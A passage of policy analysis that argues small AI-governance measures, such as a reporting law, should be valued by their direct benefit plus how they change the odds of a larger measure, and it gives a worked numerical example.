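A company that tested each closure separately would reject all four. It should evaluate them together, then either pay for all four or spend the money elsewhere. If it could only ever afford two, they would lower the risk by less than 1 point. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues similarly that if everyone who might cooperate still couldn't reach the threshold, the group has no more reason to try than any one member does.

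The first closure is still worth making if it leads to the other three. Bostrom gives a similar reason for starting early on existential risk. He argues that building the capacity to deal with larger risks later in the century matters more than reducing the small ones we can tackle today, and that funding analysis may be among the most cost-effective first steps.

The value of a small step that affects the chance of a larger one is its direct effect plus an indirect effect, which is the change in that chance multiplied by the larger step's value. Suppose a reporting law has a direct benefit of 0.1 units, and a later law that lets regulators block dangerous models would be worth 10. If the first law raises the chance of the second from 20% to 25%, that increase is worth 0.5 units, five times the first law's direct benefit. But if legislators decide they have dealt with AI and the chance falls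 to 15%, the first law has a net effect of −0.4 units.

Supporters of a small first step should therefore be able to say what the larger step is, who would take it, and what the first step would give those people that they don't have now, such as incident data, trained inspectors or legal powers. They should also set a date for checking whether the first step has delivered this. If they can't do these things, the measure should be judged on its direct effect alone.
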